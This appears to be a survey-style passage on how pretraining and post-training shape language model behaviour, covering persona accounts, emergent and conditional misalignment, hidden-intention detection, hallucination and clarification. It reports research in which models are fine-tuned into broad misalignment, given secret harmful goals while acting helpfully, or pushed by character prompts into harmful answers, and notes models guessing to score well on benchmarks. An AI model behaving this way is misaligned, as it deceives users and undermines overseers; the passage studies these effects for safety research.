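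The conditionally trained model still learned by next-token prediction, and its loss was still lowest when it matched the data. But the data now contained labels, so the model could learn what follows the "good" marker separately from what follows the "bad" one. A model trained on next-token prediction can follow a preference if the prompt includes a signal that predicted the preferred kind of text in the training data. Ordinary web text mixes wanted and unwanted material without such labels.

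Korbak and colleagues also tried removing the bad documents from the training data. This reduced unwanted output considerably, but on the personal information and code style tasks it lowered the model's general ability more than any other method did. Conditional training roughly matched ordinary pretraining on language benchmarks, but not at writing working code.

The researchers then compared their method with the usual practice of pretraining first and correcting afterwards. On personal information, the model that had markers from the start scored 0.0013 detected items per character, while a model that had them only for the second half of training scored 0.0018. Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better to avoid learning the behaviour than to unlearn it. That may be right, but the first model also received twice as much feedback, so the comparison doesn't separate the timing of the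 feedback from its amount.

The experiment has other limits. The models were tiny, with 124 million parameters. The same classifiers labelled the training data and scored the results, so some of the improvement could reflect the classifiers' own errors. The code experiment measured style violations, not bugs, so it didn't directly test Chen and colleagues' idea for reducing bugs. When another language model searched for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, the scores kept getting worse over ten rounds without clearly levelling off. The model being tested had still learned from the toxic text, and a suitable prompt could bring some of it out.

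The experiment doesn't explain why models fail to do what the user asks. A classifier can call a sentence rude without knowing what came before it, but whether a text fulfils a request depends on the request, and none of the three properties captures that. The experiment also doesn't explain how an ordinary base model, which has no markers to go by, infers from a prompt what kind of text to continue. Three buggy solutions in the prompt still made Codex's code worse when the prompt also contained a plain instruction to write correct code.

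## Inferring which speaker to continue

According to one proposal, a base model works out what kind of text to continue by inferring who is writing it. Pretraining text comes from many people with different knowledge, habits and aims, so a good guess about the writer makes the next words easier to predict. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) uses "persona" for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona if the values behind the writing stay consistent.

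### A mixture of speakers

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ a possible continuation and $z$ a possible speaker. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The first factor is the probability that the speaker is $z$, given the prompt. The second is the probability that this speaker would continue with $y$. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright et al., 2026) models human conversation with a version of this formula in which $z$ also includes the speaker's current emotions, beliefs and goals.

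For example, suppose a file contains one function with an off-by-one error, and the prompt then describes a second function. This prompt fits two kinds of programmer. Careful programmers put a bug in 5% of their functions, careless ones put a bug in 50%, and one programmer in five is careless (all these numbers are made up). Given the existing bug, the probability that the programmer is careless is

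$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.71$$

The next function then has a bug with probability $0.71 \times 0.5 + 0.29 \times 0.05$, or about 37%. More bugs in the file would raise this probability further.

| Buggy functions already in the file | Probability that the programmer is careless | Probability of a bug in the next function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 14% |
| 1 | 71% | 37% |
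| 3 | 99.6% | 50% |

This may explain why a plain instruction to write correct code helped Codex so little. Careless programmers are also trying to write correct code, so the instruction hardly changes who seems to be writing or how often that person makes mistakes. The mixture also explains how a model can have an ability without using it. The network can still produce the careful programmer's code, but it gives that code very little weight.

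We can't learn much about a network from the formula alone, because we can split any probability distribution this way. The empirical claim is that the network contains something that works like $z$, and that evidence about a speaker from one kind of text affects what the model writes in quite different kinds.

### The Persona Selection Model

The idea is several years old. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus treated the assistant as one of many characters that a language model can play. Shanahan and colleagues (2023) also described language models as simulators of many characters. Kang and colleagues credit Andreas (2022) with the view that learning to predict the next token in text by many authors leads a model to represent a speaker's hidden state.

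Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, claim no originality for the basic idea, but they state it more formally and collect the evidence for it. They work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of an AI assistant: helpful, rude, manipulative and so on. Post-training then supplies evidence about which version is the right one. If a training example pairs the prompt $x$ with the response $y$, then personas that would have given $y$ gain weight and the others lose it:

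$$p_{\text{new}}(z) \propto p_{\text{old}}(z)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

Post-training still leaves a distribution over personas, so the prompt can shift it further. To predict what the system will do, one asks what the assistant character would do. Marks and colleagues think the strict version of this view, in which post-training only reweights personas, is somewhat too strong. *The Persona Selection Model* allows that post-training may also add new abilities, such as the syntax for operating software tools, and that the model may fall out of character altogether.

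Kang and colleagues describe the same change in terms of the mixture. In a base model, the likely personality of the speaker depends on the prompt. After instruction tuning, the personality stays largely the same across prompts, and only things like the speaker's goals still vary. Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with their tuned versions on five collections of conversations. The base models assigned human replies about the same probability as their own, while the tuned models assigned human replies a much lower probability than their own.

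If post-training selects and refines a persona from the corpus, the assistant should have some traits that no developer chose. Marks and colleagues give several examples. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a small vending business, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding a secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. Almost any continuation of that line would mention a secret goal, so the example isn't evidence that the model had one, but the choice of paperclips almost certainly came from the corpus.

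### Looking for the assistant inside the network

These anecdotes could have other explanations, so it helps to look inside the network. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts per role. For each role, the researchers averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that fitted the role, which gave a vector (a list of numbers). They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most.

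In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to professional ones such as reviewers and consultants. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the two most extreme roles, the default assistant was 0.03 from the professional end. On the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either end. The design may explain some of this. The researchers asked the models to play a role in every case except the default one, and a direction that separates role-playing from not role-playing would look similar.

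The results from base models are harder to explain that way. When the base version of Gemma 2 27B processed the tuned model's answers, its main directions were nearly identical to the tuned model's. Lu and colleagues also added the direction that points towards the assistant in tuned models to the internal activity of two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants, and fewer people with a religious purpose. So the base models already had a direction for helpful professionals, which post-training seems to have reused.

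The three models leave this persona fairly easily. They gave harmful answers to 65% to 89% of prompts that asked for a harmful character, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% of the same questions without a character. They also moved away from the assistant end of the axis during conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI, even though nobody was trying to trick them. Preventing the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B from falling below a set point on the axis cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability.

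Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a prediction of the Persona Selection Model more directly. If post-training only selects a persona, the base model should already be able to predict how that persona writes. In a hidden instruction, Amram told the tuned Olmo 3 7B model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The tuned model then answered everyday moral dilemmas, and filters removed any answer that looked suspicious. Amram used the base version of Olmo 3 to compute how probable each remaining answer would be from an assistant with this secret desire and from an ordinary assistant, which compares $p(y \mid x, z)$ for two values of $z$.

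Over sets of 30 answers, the comparison scored 0.94 at distinguishing the secretly harmful model from the same model without the instruction, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 when asked directly which hidden prompt had produced the answers, and the model that had written them scored 0.36. The base model's predictions therefore capture detailed differences in how assistants write, including some that a tuned model fails to identify. But Amram supplied the descriptions of the two assistants, so the experiment doesn't show the other half of the mixture, that a base model would infer the secret desire without help.

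### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Some striking evidence for personas comes from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code when users asked for ordinary code. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training examples.

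According to the persona account, someone who slips security holes into other people's code without telling them is probably malicious, or at least subversive, and would behave badly elsewhere too. If so, training on the same code should cause less misalignment when the user has asked for insecure code, because writing it is then just following instructions. Marks and colleagues report that it does. They also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that controls emergent misalignment and also appears when the model processes quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

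Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show that a fine-tuned model's misalignment can depend on the topic of the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as what to do about boredom on a road trip. When they changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of answers were misaligned.

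A second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asked for each answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour didn't remove the effect of such cues.

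In the mixture, $p(z \mid x)$ depends on the prompt, so mentioning a fishing trip in the prompt can make a malicious speaker more probable. Dubiński and colleagues accordingly suggest that models learn "conditional personas". This preserves the account but weakens it. A persona is supposed to have consistent values, and a request for a Python string is little evidence of anyone's values. If every cue can have its own persona, the account no longer predicts much about how training will generalize.

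The explanation for requested insecure code has a similar problem. Telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable prevents misalignment on standard tests, but Dubiński and colleagues found that system prompts of a similar form could then trigger it, even some with the opposite meaning. A model that had simply learned to follow instructions shouldn't behave worse when told to behave well.

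Misalignment also spreads unevenly, though one might expect it to spread evenly if the model had taken on a generally malicious character. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad responses in three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. Some of this difference is probably because certain tasks, such as summarizing a maths passage, leave little room for malice.

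In a second experiment, Askin and colleagues pretrained a small model on artificial sequences of symbols, in which every task had two valid ways of answering. They trained it to use the first way everywhere, and then to use the second way for one task in one domain. The second way spread to other tasks and domains, again more readily where the tasks were similar. This data contains no human characters, though one could call answering in the second way a trait of a speaker. So a narrow change can spread without human characters, and emergent misalignment by itself is only moderate evidence that a language model draws on human personas.

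### Adding characters to the training data

Researchers can also add characters to the training data and see whether the assistant behaves like them. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, none containing an AI, in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In 100 of the stories, the person asking for help becomes rude, and the helper starts giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Another model then played the user in ordinary conversations with the fine-tuned assistant. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none in which the user stayed polite. An assistant trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

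The assistant was more likely to pick up habits from characters who resembled it. In one dataset, helpful characters started talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training, the assistant tended to talk about bees. When a system prompt gave it an unhelpful personality, it picked up more habits from the unhelpful characters. It also picked up more habits from characters affiliated with elite universities than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious ones, although the affiliation played no role in the stories.

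*Story Imprinting* describes these results as a possible conflict with the Persona Selection Model. Under that model, one predicts the effect of a training example by asking what sort of assistant would give that response. Here, the response was a story the user had asked for, and writing a story about a treacherous helper isn't much evidence that the assistant is treacherous. A proponent could reply that the stories changed the language model's expectations about helpful people in general, and that it represents the assistant as one of them. The preference for similar characters fits that reply well. If the reply is right, training can change what a persona is like, as well as which persona the language model selects.

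Synthetic Persona Pretraining adds the desired character much earlier. Minder and colleagues pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted a short first-person comment in which an assistant reflects on the text, following a written set of values. The comments appeared throughout pretraining for some models and only in the final stage for others. All the models then received the same post-training.

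Models that had the comments from the start followed the written values better and chose fewer risky options in moral dilemmas unlike anything in their training. Adding the comments only at the end didn't improve choices in the dilemmas. The advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model. Korbak and colleagues' earlier comparison of early and late feedback varied the amount of feedback along with its timing, but here both groups learned from the same comments, so timing is a better explanation. But late comments worked at least as well as early ones against attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

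These results support the claim that an assistant's values depend partly on its pretraining text. They are less informative about where an ordinary assistant gets its values, because the same special marker introduced every comment and, later, the assistant's replies. The model therefore didn't have to find a suitable persona among millions of unlabelled writers. The benefits also shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character from pretraining.

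### A coin flip on the user's turn

If the assistant is only a character, its preferences should affect what the assistant says but not what the model predicts other people will say. Marks and colleagues tested this with a user message that stops just before the result of a coin flip. The flip decides whether the user will ask for the odds of rolling a seven with two dice or for a program to poison a city's water supply as effectively as possible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads", which led to the dice problem, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, it consistently favoured the harmless task, while its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

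This fits the account poorly because post-training normally adjusts a model only on the assistant's words. It gives the model no direct signal about what users will write, let alone how their coin flips will land.

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the test on open models with 400 prompts. The prompts varied the order of the tasks and which side of the coin was assigned to the harmful one, so that any bias toward the word "heads" would cancel out. Base models gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. Most tuned models favoured the harmless task. The tuned Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome a probability of about 83%, and Llama 3.1 8B gave it about 54%. The effect generally grew with model size within a family. One small Gemma model slightly favoured the harmful task, and nobody has explained why.

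For one model, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, Nguyen could test versions saved at each stage of training. The bias appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse chat responses. A sister model whose pairs compared the quality of reasoning never developed it. Fine-tuning on harmful advice on a narrow topic also changed the bias, although the users in that data made only ordinary requests. Two of the three harmful datasets made Llama 3.1 8B favour the harmful task, while the Qwen models' preference for the harmless task only shrank.

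The bias seems to follow the assistant's preferences rather than what the models learned about users from post-training data. Safety training contains many harmful requests, so a model that learned about users from it should predict more harmful requests, not fewer.

Marks and colleagues suggest three ways to accommodate the result:

- The assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes, including other speakers' words, but the underlying predictor still has no goals of its own.
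- The model has learned to predict stories in which events go the way the assistant would like.
- The network as a whole has taken on the assistant's preferences, so that the assistant is no longer just a character that it simulates.

The first explanation is compatible with most of the Persona Selection Model, but the third is incompatible with its central distinction between the character and the predictor. None of the explanations is compatible with the strict version, in which the tuned model is a neutral predictor that has only learned which assistant to expect.

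### What would refute the account

Nguyen's results are consistent with two explanations: the assistant character's traits leak into the user's turn, or the predictor has preferences of its own. Nguyen proposes training models to play several distinct characters and checking whether the bias on the user's turn changes with the character. Another test would be to rewrite the coin flip so that it concerns only third parties. If the bias persisted in a text with no assistant, leakage would be a less natural explanation, though a proponent could still argue that the traits leak everywhere.

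The Persona Selection Model is generally hard to test against behaviour. Marks and colleagues would count it as evidence against the model if an assistant behaved very differently from any person or character in the corpus. But assistants already do some very odd things. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct, and then apologized for the confusion. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the language model trying to portray a coherent assistant and failing. That may well be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and other behaviour counts as a failed portrayal, then behaviour alone can't refute it. They list more precise formulations and testable predictions as future work.

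Comparisons with the base model are more promising because their results could have counted against the account. They would have done so if Minder and colleagues had found that early comments made no difference after identical post-training, or if Amram's base model had scored at chance. The account would also be weaker if tuned models relied mostly on internal features that their base models lack. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, such features made up less than 1% of the total, although some related to refusals and to false information.

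Those proportions could change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which can produce goal-directed behaviour without human text to imitate, as in programs that learned chess and Go from scratch. Marks and colleagues noticed no decline in the account's usefulness during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal, but they did not measure it. Repeating Amram's test at successive stages of a long reinforcement learning run would show whether the base model becomes a worse guide to the assistant.

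## Guessing when facts or instructions are missing

A language model has to infer more than who is speaking. A prompt may ask for a fact that the training text hardly mentions, or for a task that the user has only half described. In both cases the model tends to give a likely guess, even when "I don't know" or a question would serve the user better.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but he was born in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood like this a hallucination. They also use the word for claims that a given text or image doesn't support.

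### Errors from an error-free corpus

Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce such errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Their proof links generating valid text to the easier job of recognizing it. Imagine a quiz in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are random picks from a set of plausible errors, $E$. A language model can take this quiz if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set. Then

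$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{quiz}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, $\text{err}_{\text{quiz}}$ is the share of quiz items it gets wrong, and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution assign to accepted statements.

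A model can fail the quiz by accepting false statements, which it will sometimes generate because each has a probability above $1/|E|$. It can also fail by rejecting true statements. Suppose the true statements it rejects make up 10% of the training distribution. If $\delta$ is near zero, about 10% of the model's output must also be statements it would reject. Most of that output must be false, because the rejected true statements are few and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the quiz.

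Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would lower the loss. For a birthday, the ratio of valid responses to errors, $|V|/|E|$, is also small, since there are only two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. If the corpus doesn't contain the date, the model can't tell it from the other 364, so it does badly on the quiz and must generate errors.

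For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also estimate a minimum error rate. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. Although a model could remember a fact it saw once, the share of such facts matters because it indicates how much the corpus leaves out. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if 20% of birthday mentions are about people who appear only once, about 20% of new mentions will be about people who haven't appeared at all.

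The exact bound subtracts several corrections, one of which is $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 0.12. If 20% of those examples contain a fact that appears only once, the bound guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%, even with $\delta$ at zero. With a hundred million examples, it guarantees at least about 18%. The rule of thumb is therefore reasonable only for very large collections of facts.

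The examples of people saying "I don't know" in the corpus do little to teach a model when to abstain, because people say it when they themselves lack the knowledge. A model that imitates them will abstain on questions that writers couldn't answer, which may not be the ones it can't answer.

Xu and colleagues (2024), among others, argue that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues reply that this holds only for base models. A program that looked up answers in a database, did sums with a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would model ordinary text very poorly. Post-training could in principle make an assistant more like such a program, so the theorem doesn't explain why assistants still guess.

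### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame guessing on the way developers test their models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined work this way. The exception, WildBench, can give partial credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who optimizes for such all-or-nothing scores will end up with a model that guesses.

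They propose to tell the model a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has a probability $c$ of being right, its expected score is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $c$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score for two levels of confidence.

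| Threshold $t$ | Points lost per error | Answering at 60% confidence | Answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

(The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The first row is ordinary grading, under which answering is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to include these penalties, because a few separate hallucination tests would do little to offset all the tests that reward guessing.

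The arithmetic is sound, but it only shows what an ideal test-taker would do, and it's less clear how much benchmark scores shape post-training. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (Chang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes fabrication to instruction tuning on facts the model never learned in pretraining, which teaches it to give definite answers to questions it knows nothing about. Kalai and colleagues themselves cite a finding by Gekhman and colleagues (2024) that fine-tuning on new information can first lower and then raise the rate of hallucination. Better scoring wouldn't remove that cause, and it would do little for a model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning than before.

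### Requests that fit several intentions

Right-or-wrong grading also gives no credit for asking a clarifying question, although users often leave out something important. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gives the example "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, describe the problem with a formula like the one for a mixture of speakers. If $C$ is the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intention and $R$ a response, then

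$$p(R \mid C) = \sum_I p(I \mid C)\, p(R \mid I)$$

One argument is that when a conversation doesn't make the user's intention clear, the model falls back on what an average user would want. Suppose half the people who ask about Annie mean the 1982 film. A model that always answers about that film then satisfies half of them. If a right answer is worth one point to the user, and having to reply to a question first takes away a tenth of a point, asking is worth 0.9 and answering at once is worth 0.5. Answering at once would be better only if one reading had a probability above 90%. But asking would score zero on a benchmark with no user to reply.

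Chang and colleagues sort failures into three groups:

- understanding instructions, where models lose information in long texts or over several turns;
- reasoning about intentions, where models mishandle contradictory instructions, false information, vague wording or implied meanings such as sarcasm;
- generating reliably, which includes fabrication.

This grouping distinguishes guesses about vague wording from guesses about facts, although in both cases the model responds as if nothing were missing. Contradictory instructions are a separate problem because the prompt contains too much information rather than too little.

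### A task revealed over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a user supplies the missing details later. They split 600 instructions into pieces, covering six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and school maths problems. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it gets the detail about melting will say three hours, but the right answer is five.

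GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models, ten times on each instruction. When the models got all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95% of their score on the original instruction, so the splitting itself did little harm. When they got the pieces one at a time, they kept only 61% on average. This is the 39% drop in the paper's abstract. (The introduction gives a fall from 90% to 65%, which is 25 percentage points.)

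Scores on the models' best attempts fell much less. The 90th-percentile score across the ten attempts fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but not consistently.

Early guesses seem to be a large part of the problem. On the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The timing wasn't random, so the problems themselves may explain some of this difference. But a conversation ended as soon as the model got the answer right, so guessing early gave it more attempts, and it still scored lower.

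A wrong answer also stays in the conversation and becomes part of the next prompt. When the simulated user restated every detail at the end, GPT-4o's average over four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same details without the earlier conversation. Codex similarly wrote worse code after buggy code, but GPT-4o had produced the bad text itself.

Liu and colleagues object that the simulated user is too passive, because a real person would often correct a wrong assumption. They consider early answers a rational result of training for helpfulness, and they claim that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap, since the missing information isn't in the conversation. Their argument holds for the early turns, but by the end of Laban and Hayashi's conversations the user has revealed everything, so missing information can't explain why the final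 answer is wrong.

Training also helps more than their argument implies. *Found in Conversation* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to wait for the whole request before answering, which raised its accuracy on requests revealed in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. Accuracy was almost as high (70.1%) when the model generated its own examples of waiting, so it apparently didn't need to learn this from a stronger model.

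Users may also change their minds, which leaves outdated instructions in the conversation. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that eight models solved fewer tasks when they had to work out the final request from such a conversation than when they got the request alone. Giving them the correct final request alongside the conversation helped, but they still did worse than with the request alone, much as restating the details only partly helped GPT-4o.

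### Whether models ask

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. Most models recognized 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but none asked for clarification in more than about 5% of cases when they had to answer the same questions. The gap is smaller than it looks because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and the prompt asked for an answer. These are also older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

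Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, provide newer evidence from research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To learn what people leave out, they studied 176 questions that three junior researchers had to rewrite after an unsatisfactory answer. The first versions most often lacked limits on scope (45%), precise terms (37%) or preferences about the answer (33%). They then removed such details from benchmark questions and scored each report against the full question. The table shows the results on one benchmark, ResearchQA, when they removed all three kinds of detail.

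| Agent | Score, complete question | Score, vague question | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% |

GPT-5.4 asked far more often than the other two, but it still went ahead without asking in more than four cases out of five. When only the scope was missing, it asked in at most 1.7% of cases. The scoring presumably gives little credit to a response that only asks a question, which is the fault Kalai and colleagues criticize, so some of GPT-5.4's loss may come from asking when it should.

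When a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The vague questions did not make the citations significantly less accurate, so a user could check every reference in such a report without noticing that it answers a different question.

Models need to ask useful questions, not just more questions. *LHAW* (2026) examined the questions agents asked a simulated user during long tasks. GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) found that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. Training looks more promising. *Learning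 to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewarded models for questions that proved useful in simulated conversations, and the improvement carried over to human users.

### When a guess counts as misalignment

Under the Codex test, whether a model is misaligned depends on which output the user would have preferred. If DeepSeek-V3 never learned Kalai's birthday, failing to give it isn't misalignment. But the prompt asked for the date only if the model knew it, so the user would have preferred an admission of ignorance, which the model can certainly write. To count as misaligned, the model must also be able to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answers are correct, and giving three different dates in three attempts is a fairly strong hint of uncertainty. The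 birthday guess therefore probably counts as misalignment, while a false date that a model learned from a bad source and repeats every time probably doesn't.

In the tonsillectomy example, the shortened prompt doesn't show which kind of bleeding the user meant. The agent can't distinguish the two intentions, so the prompt is at fault if the agent chooses the wrong one. Failing to ask could still be misalignment if the user would have preferred a question and the agent was capable of noticing that it needed to ask. Su and Cardie's results give only partial evidence of that capability, and Liu and colleagues point out that users often expect an immediate, provisional answer.

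The case for misalignment is strongest at the end of the conversations Laban and Hayashi studied. By then the user has supplied every detail, and the models can usually solve the same tasks when they get those details all at once.

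## What instruction tuning and human feedback repair and distort

Developers deal with these failures mainly through post-training, which brings models much closer to what users ask for. It also creates a new gap, because the last stage of training rewards models based on predicted human approval. InstructGPT is a convenient example, since Ouyang and colleagues published the formulas and the size of each dataset.

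### From demonstrations to a reward

The first step was instruction tuning, which made 16 passes through about 13,000 prompts with responses written by contractors. After the first pass, the model was already getting worse at predicting responses it hadn't seen, but people liked its outputs better after further passes, so even at this stage prediction was not a reliable measure of how good an assistant the model was.

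For the second step, contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs a score $r(x,y)$. Training lowers

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred response scores one point higher, the reward model is in effect predicting that a contractor would choose it 73% of the time, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. Nothing in this formula refers to truth or usefulness, except as far as they affected the contractors' choices.

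Reward models correctly predicted about 70% of choices by contractors whose rankings were not in the models' training data, slightly below the rate at which contractors agreed with each other.

Training in the third step, on about 31,000 prompts, raises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the instruction-tuned model from the first step. Averaged over the responses that $\pi$ writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence from $\pi$ to $\pi_0$, so this term is called the KL penalty. It makes a response costly if the instruction-tuned model would hardly ever have written it. The purpose is to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model learned to judge.

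The response probabilities that maximize this objective are

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This has the same form as the update in the Persona Selection Model, with responses in place of personas. Ouyang and colleagues found that values of $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02 worked best. At 0.02, scoring just 0.1 higher than another response multiplies a response's relative odds by $e^5$, or about 150. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the penalty is clearly weaker than it sounds. Among responses that the instruction-tuned model might plausibly write, the reward model's scores mostly determine which ones become more likely.

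Reinforcement learning also lowered the model's scores on some public benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in pretraining updates, which worked better than increasing $\beta$. The resulting model still trailed GPT-3 on translation and two reading-comprehension tests.

### How little it takes to bring out instruction following

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, argue that a good base model needs very few demonstrations. Their superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mostly teaches it which format to use when responding to users. To test this, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. Most of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow.

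Crowd workers judged the resulting model, LIMA, at least as good as GPT-4 on 43% of 300 prompts, and at least as good as DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%. These figures include ties, so workers preferred GPT-4 outright on 57% of prompts, but LIMA's results are still remarkable for 1,000 training examples. In tests on a smaller model, more varied prompts and better responses helped, while adding examples alone did little.

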